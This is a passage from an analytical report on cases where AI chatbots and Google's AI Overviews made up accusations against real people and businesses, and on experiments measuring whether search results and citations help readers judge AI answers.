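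By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a new model that could search the web, and ChatGPT no longer told the story. Noyb credits search for the change. That is plausible, since a model may be more likely to decline to answer if it finds nothing about a private person. But the model changed at the same time, and a model can also give different answers to the same question, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. The complaint itself only suggests that search might make the false story less likely.

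The answers after the change were also unreliable. When TechCrunch (2025) asked ChatGPT who Holmen was, it displayed photos of several different people and reported that it couldn't find any information. On a second try, it described him as a musician and songwriter and named an album. That description hardly fits the private man in the complaint, so ChatGPT may have found somebody else or made up a career. Either error would do far less damage than falsely reporting a murder conviction, but ChatGPT should have abstained both times.

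### Marsha Blackburn and Gemma

Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, is far better documented than Hood or Holmen. At the end of October 2025, she complained to Google about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download and run themselves without any search tool. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma falsely described an accusation of sexual misconduct during a state senate campaign in 1987 and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn wrote in her first letter to Google that none of it was true, including the year of the campaign.

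The invented links suggest that Gemma was answering from memory, because a search returns the addresses of existing pages. They don't prove it, since some of the search tools that the Tow Center tested also made up links.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to Android Authority, the company said it had not meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers, and it kept the model available to developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that the removal did not address copies already in use. Her follow-up letter, in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), also says Google called such errors unavoidable in all language models. She replied that Google's main model, Gemini, did not make up an allegation when asked the same question.

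She is right that Google could prevent this particular answer by training the assistant to decline. But her comparison doesn't show why the results differed. Gemini may have searched the web, been trained on more information about her, or had stricter rules about accusations.

Blackburn also accuses Google of bias against conservatives, citing herself and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as examples. Two examples are not enough to establish bias. That would require asking Gemma the same question about many senators from both parties and comparing the answers.

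### A researcher checks his own biography

Complaints tend to record only the worst answers. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) also includes less dramatic errors. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist in Stockholm, asked 33 models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked each answer against what he knew about himself. He used the developer interfaces with one plain prompt, so the models presumably answered from memory.

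Thirteen models made no errors. The other 20 made between one and at least ten each, and most of the inventions were close to the truth:

| Kind of invention | What models wrote | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | Born in 1978 | Born in 1981 |
| Education | Doctorate from Bordeaux or Lille, in 2007 or 2009 | Doctorate from Rennes, in 2008 |
| Earlier jobs | Research post at McGill or Gothenburg | Research post at Darmstadt |
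| Research | Wrote a program called AstOrGen | Wrote a program called Astor |
| Awards | Won a European Research Council grant | Did not win one |

Several models also made up research groups, with acronyms, for a French computer scientist. A reader who didn't know him would have trouble spotting the false statements, because someone in his position could easily have studied in Bordeaux or worked at McGill.

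Monperrus counts errors per answer, which favours short answers. The longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest and had the most errors, while the shortest had none. Some models with perfect scores may therefore have had less information about Monperrus than models that made mistakes. He gives no count of true statements, so neither precision nor recall can be calculated.

He considers himself representative of ordinary people, but as a professor with many publications, he has left far more text online than Holmen has. The results also come from one answer per model about one man, which is too little to rank the models. They are more useful as a catalogue of errors, which includes no invented crimes, perhaps because nothing in the prompt or his public record suggested one.

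### Wolf River Electric and Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews draw on search results but can still contain false accusations. In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, searched for "wolf river electric lawsuit". The AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices.

Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) goes through the four sources the summary cited. Two of them, the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies and a local news report about it, never mention Wolf River. The other two are a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer review. Wolf River denies that either one reports such a lawsuit, but it doesn't claim that they never mention the company. The system may therefore have combined pages about Wolf River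 with pages about the lawsuit.

Other searches produced different versions, including one that dated the invented lawsuit to March 2024 and listed Wolf River among several "solar lending companies", although the company doesn't lend money. This looks like the same mistake with a second set of defendants. The sources were real and at least two were accurate, so this was a misattribution, a kind of error that was rare in the BBC news test.

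Google's search box made the problem worse by suggesting phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" when people typed the company's name. Google bases these suggestions partly on what other people search for, so worried customers who searched for the false report could have helped to spread it.

Google told the New York Times that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the false claim about a lawsuit in November 2025, according to the newspaper's report, republished as The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Google's fix evidently did not carry over to similar queries. Wolf River attributes $388,000 in cancelled contracts to the summaries and is seeking at least $110 million in damages. In January 2026, a federal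 judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

### More lawsuits over searched answers

James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence, which he is not. One overview cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the article contained no such statement. Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison, as dramatized in the television series "Black Bird," so the system may have confused the two men, much as ChatGPT misstated Hood's role in the bribery case. A judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene amended it to include more allegedly false statements, which he dates to that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's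 *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). No court has ruled on whether his allegations are true.

The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender. He says he lost a concert because of the false summary, which Search Engine Journal reports no longer appears. A German court held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraud. Google announced an appeal in June 2026 (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*, Reuters).

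Starbuck is also suing Google over false statements by Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Google says that most of his claims date from 2023 and that it dealt with them then. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, including his theory that Google deliberately built bias into the model. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he got this theory from the chatbot itself. The chatbot's statement is poor evidence of Google's motives, as is the explanation that States United got from Google's AI.

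The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had counted nine libel suits over AI answers in American courts by June 2026. His post *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) distinguishes complete inventions from answers that merge two people with similar names, as Battle v. Microsoft alleges, and from answers that exaggerate a real document. In the two newest suits, a man who settled a case with US financial regulators, who had accused him of fraud, objects to AI answers from Google and X that said a court had found him responsible for it. The court made no such finding. A model can exaggerate a document in this way even when a web search has retrieved the correct page.

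We can't estimate how often models make false accusations from nine lawsuits, because a person who sues has to discover the false answer, be able to pay a lawyer and have a case that the law recognizes. For example, a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's suit against OpenAI partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim had not believed it. Suppose a search engine summarizes results for 100 million searches about people each month, and one summary in a million contains a false accusation. That would be 100 false accusations a month, but a test with a few thousand questions would probably find none.

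AI Overviews appear to people who never chose to ask a chatbot, and the people they describe can find them by searching for their own names. The prominence of Overviews in these suits therefore doesn't show that models with web search are more dangerous than models answering from memory.

### What the cases have in common

No single feature is present in all four of the main cases:

| Subject | Did the question suggest wrongdoing? | How much had others written about the subject? | Links in the answer |
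|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | Yes, it concerned a bribery scandal | Probably little outside the scandal | None reported |
| Holmen | No | Almost nothing | None |
| Blackburn | Yes | A great deal, but nothing about such an accusation | Invented |
| Wolf River | Yes, the search included "lawsuit" | Some articles and reviews | Real, but did not support the claim |

Most text that follows a question about an accusation describes that accusation, so a model that has learned to guess when it lacks a fact may answer a leading question by making up the details. A neutral question can also lead to a false accusation, as it did in Holmen's case. Blackburn's fame didn't prevent the error, because few pages state that a senator has *not* faced a particular accusation.

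Biographies and news reports also require specifics, such as dates, ages, places and prison terms. A model writing in either form will tend to supply all of these, whether or not it has the facts. The 21-year sentence in Holmen's story is realistic because it is Norway's maximum, according to the answer, but it is not evidence that a trial took place.

### When a false answer becomes a search result

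In 2023, ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley and cited news reports that did not exist. Turley wrote an article denying the accusation. When the Washington Post put the same query to Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web, Bing repeated the false accusation and cited Turley's article as its source, according to Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI*.

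Wolf River's chief executive found Reddit posts that cited the false Google results, and a later search could find those posts. Publicity can also help correct false statements. A search for Holmen's name now leads to news reports that the murder story is false, so asking a current chatbot about him no longer shows how it would treat an unknown man from Trondheim.

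## How readers judge answers with and without sources

A false answer does less harm if the reader doesn't believe it, as happened with the journalist in the Georgia libel case. Search may help readers spot mistakes, because it usually gives them links they can check. But links can also make a false answer look well researched.

Search can make an answer more accurate, easier to check, or merely more convincing. Suppose a model answering from memory names a former mayor of Ashby as the current one. If it searches, finds the council's website and names Jane Holt instead, the answer becomes more accurate, and a link to the site makes it easier to check. If it keeps the old name and adds a link to an article about the town's history, the answer only becomes more convincing. Tests that score answers against an answer key measure accuracy. To study whether sources make an answer easier to check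 or more convincing, researchers can show people the same text with and without them.

### "Catch Me if You Search"

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results make answers easier to check. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write answers to 54 general questions. Each question got one true answer, one with a small error and one with a large error. Then 560 American adults each read nine answers, three of each kind. They rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and their confidence in that rating on a similar scale.

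One group saw only the questions and answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third had to run a Google search for each question, starting from a ready-made query they could change.

| Average rating | No results (191 people) | Fixed results (192 people) | Own search (177 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of answers with small errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
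| Accuracy of answers with large errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence about true answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence about small errors | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence about large errors | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

People rated false answers 0.24 to 0.38 points lower, or about a third of a standard deviation, when they saw a fixed set of search results or ran their own searches. Only those who ran their own searches rated true answers higher than people without search results did. People without search results rated true answers 0.32 points above answers with small errors. This gap was 0.62 points for people with fixed results and 0.74 for those who ran their own searches.

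Even so, people with search results rated answers with small errors about 3.4 out of 5. That may be reasonable, since an answer with one small mistake can be mostly true. They rated answers with large errors 2.6, which is harder to justify.

Nahar and colleagues found that people were also more confident in all three kinds of answer when they ran their own searches than when they had no search results, but the difference was statistically significant only for true answers. This is a better pattern than in Kale's test, where models' stated confidence became less informative after they searched.

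About 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, so the conditions were favourable. A search about a little-known councillor might return none. The third group also had to upload a screenshot of each search, so the experiment measures how well people judge answers when they check, but not how often they would check if it were optional.

People who saw search results rated the model about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 in the group without results. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so the lower rating was fair, but it gives companies a reason not to make their models' mistakes easy to find.

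### Fact-checking with a search engine, a model or both

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared help from a search engine with help from a model. They had 48 people judge 140 of the roughly 20,000 true and false Chinese news claims in their benchmark, *CANDY*. Half of the 140 claims dated from before GPT-4o's training cutoff in November 2023 and half from after it. At each of four education levels, three people worked alone, three used the search engine Baidu, three used GPT-4o, and three used GPT-4o with web search. The table gives the percentage of claims they judged correctly.

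| Claims and kind of help | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff, no help | 58.3 | 65.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| Before cutoff, Baidu | 68.7 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| Before cutoff, GPT-4o | 79.3 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Before cutoff, GPT-4o with search | 81.0 | 82.7 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| After cutoff, no help | 61.7 | 66.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| After cutoff, Baidu | 72.3 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
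| After cutoff, GPT-4o | 74.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| After cutoff, GPT-4o with search | 76.7 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 86.7 |

GPT-4o by itself got 78% of the older claims right and 71% of the newer ones.

On the older claims, people with GPT-4o scored 4.5 points higher on average than people with Baidu, but on the newer claims they led by less than one point. Giving GPT-4o web search raised the average by 1.8 points on the older claims and 3.6 on the newer ones. The smaller lead and the larger gain from search on newer claims both fit the idea that the model's memory is less useful for events after its cutoff. But each average comes from only 12 people, and a different group used each kind of help, so chance could explain differences this small.

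Guo and colleagues write that help from the model consistently beat web search. Their figures show two exceptions, the master's group on older claims and the undergraduates on newer ones. With only three people in each cell, neither the overall pattern nor the exceptions tell us much.

Every group using GPT-4o without search did better than GPT-4o alone, so people didn't simply copy its verdicts. The lead was 1.3 points for the elementary group on older claims and 11.7 points for the master's group on newer ones. Better-educated people may have been better at noticing when the model was wrong. The study gives no score for GPT-4o alone with search, so it can't show whether people also did better than that version.

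This experiment measures how accurate people's final judgments are, so its result combines the first two effects of search. A model that searches may give a better verdict, better evidence for checking it, or both.

### Real sources can help and mislead

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant pages, some with both and some with neither. Participants could choose whether to open the links. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

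| Theta's answer | No explanation or links | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Links helped people judge Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Explanations helped when the answers were right but made people's judgments worse when they were wrong. Real assistants usually provide both. When people had explanations, adding links improved their accuracy on wrong answers by 6 points, compared with 10 points without explanations.

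The links made answers easier to check, but they also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of those answers were still incorrect.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly, so opening links may not explain the whole difference. Accuracy would probably be higher on everyday questions, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer.

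### Links that don't support the answer

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are random. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked GPT-4 ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

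Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that this increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the remaining 0.13 points could easily be due to chance.

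The 0.27 is also hard to interpret. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and people could see the web address only by hovering over it, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the rest, they couldn't have known whether the citations were relevant, so much of the difference between relevant and random citations is probably also chance. The experiment is good evidence that people trust an answer more when it seems to have sources, but weak evidence about how they react to bad sources they have seen.

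Li and Aral (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, so any difference in trust came from the presentation. Adding links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and whether the links were valid made no significant difference.

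However, most links in the "invalid" version were valid. Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, on seven of the nine questions. They left the other two answers unchanged because these already contained references that Google had invented. The result shows that people don't react to one bad link among several, but it doesn't establish that invented links raise trust as much as real ones. The increase in trust was also statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

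Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied which answers people prefer. On their website, users asked a question, received answers from two unnamed models with search, and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. They analyzed them with a formula in which the first answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d adds up the differences between the two answers, such as in length or number of citations, each multiplied by a coefficient. The larger the coefficient, the more strongly a feature goes with winning.

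Users preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages were irrelevant to the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, which means that one extra unit of either, on the study's normalized scale, would raise an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

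These figures are correlations, and users can vote for an answer without believing it. Answers with more citations may also contain more detail, which users may like for its own sake. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject or close to supporting the claim, so users weren't necessarily rewarding obviously irrelevant citations. But the nearly equal coefficients suggest that few users checked the cited pages.

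Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search while hiding its citations. Neither version clearly won overall, but on questions that asked for a fact, users preferred the version with search. Citations therefore can't be the only reason people like answers written with search. These answers may have been more accurate, or their precise names and dates may have made them more convincing, and votes can't distinguish between these explanations.

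### How often people open the sources

Links can help readers catch mistakes only if readers use them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. When a results page included one of Google's AI Overviews, people clicked on a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with an overview (26% against 16%).

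These differences remained after the researchers accounted for query length and form, but this doesn't prove that the overviews caused them. The 1% may also be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded at most three sources per overview and collected the pages in April, by which time some sources could have changed. Many searches also don't require any checking.

People open sources more often in experiments, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, about 12%, yet the students were generally satisfied with the answers. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with help from an AI that displayed about 26 citations per person. In the version that hid the source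 text until people clicked, they clicked about four times each.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants had to find the right answer and couldn't run their own searches. They opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had links, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. These studies count clicks differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable. The 1% click rate from Chapekis and colleagues is the best estimate for everyday use of Google's summaries, though people may treat chatbots differently.

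In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when an answer had links but no explanation, people opened a link 28% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong. They didn't save their checks for doubtful answers, which would have let them get by with few.
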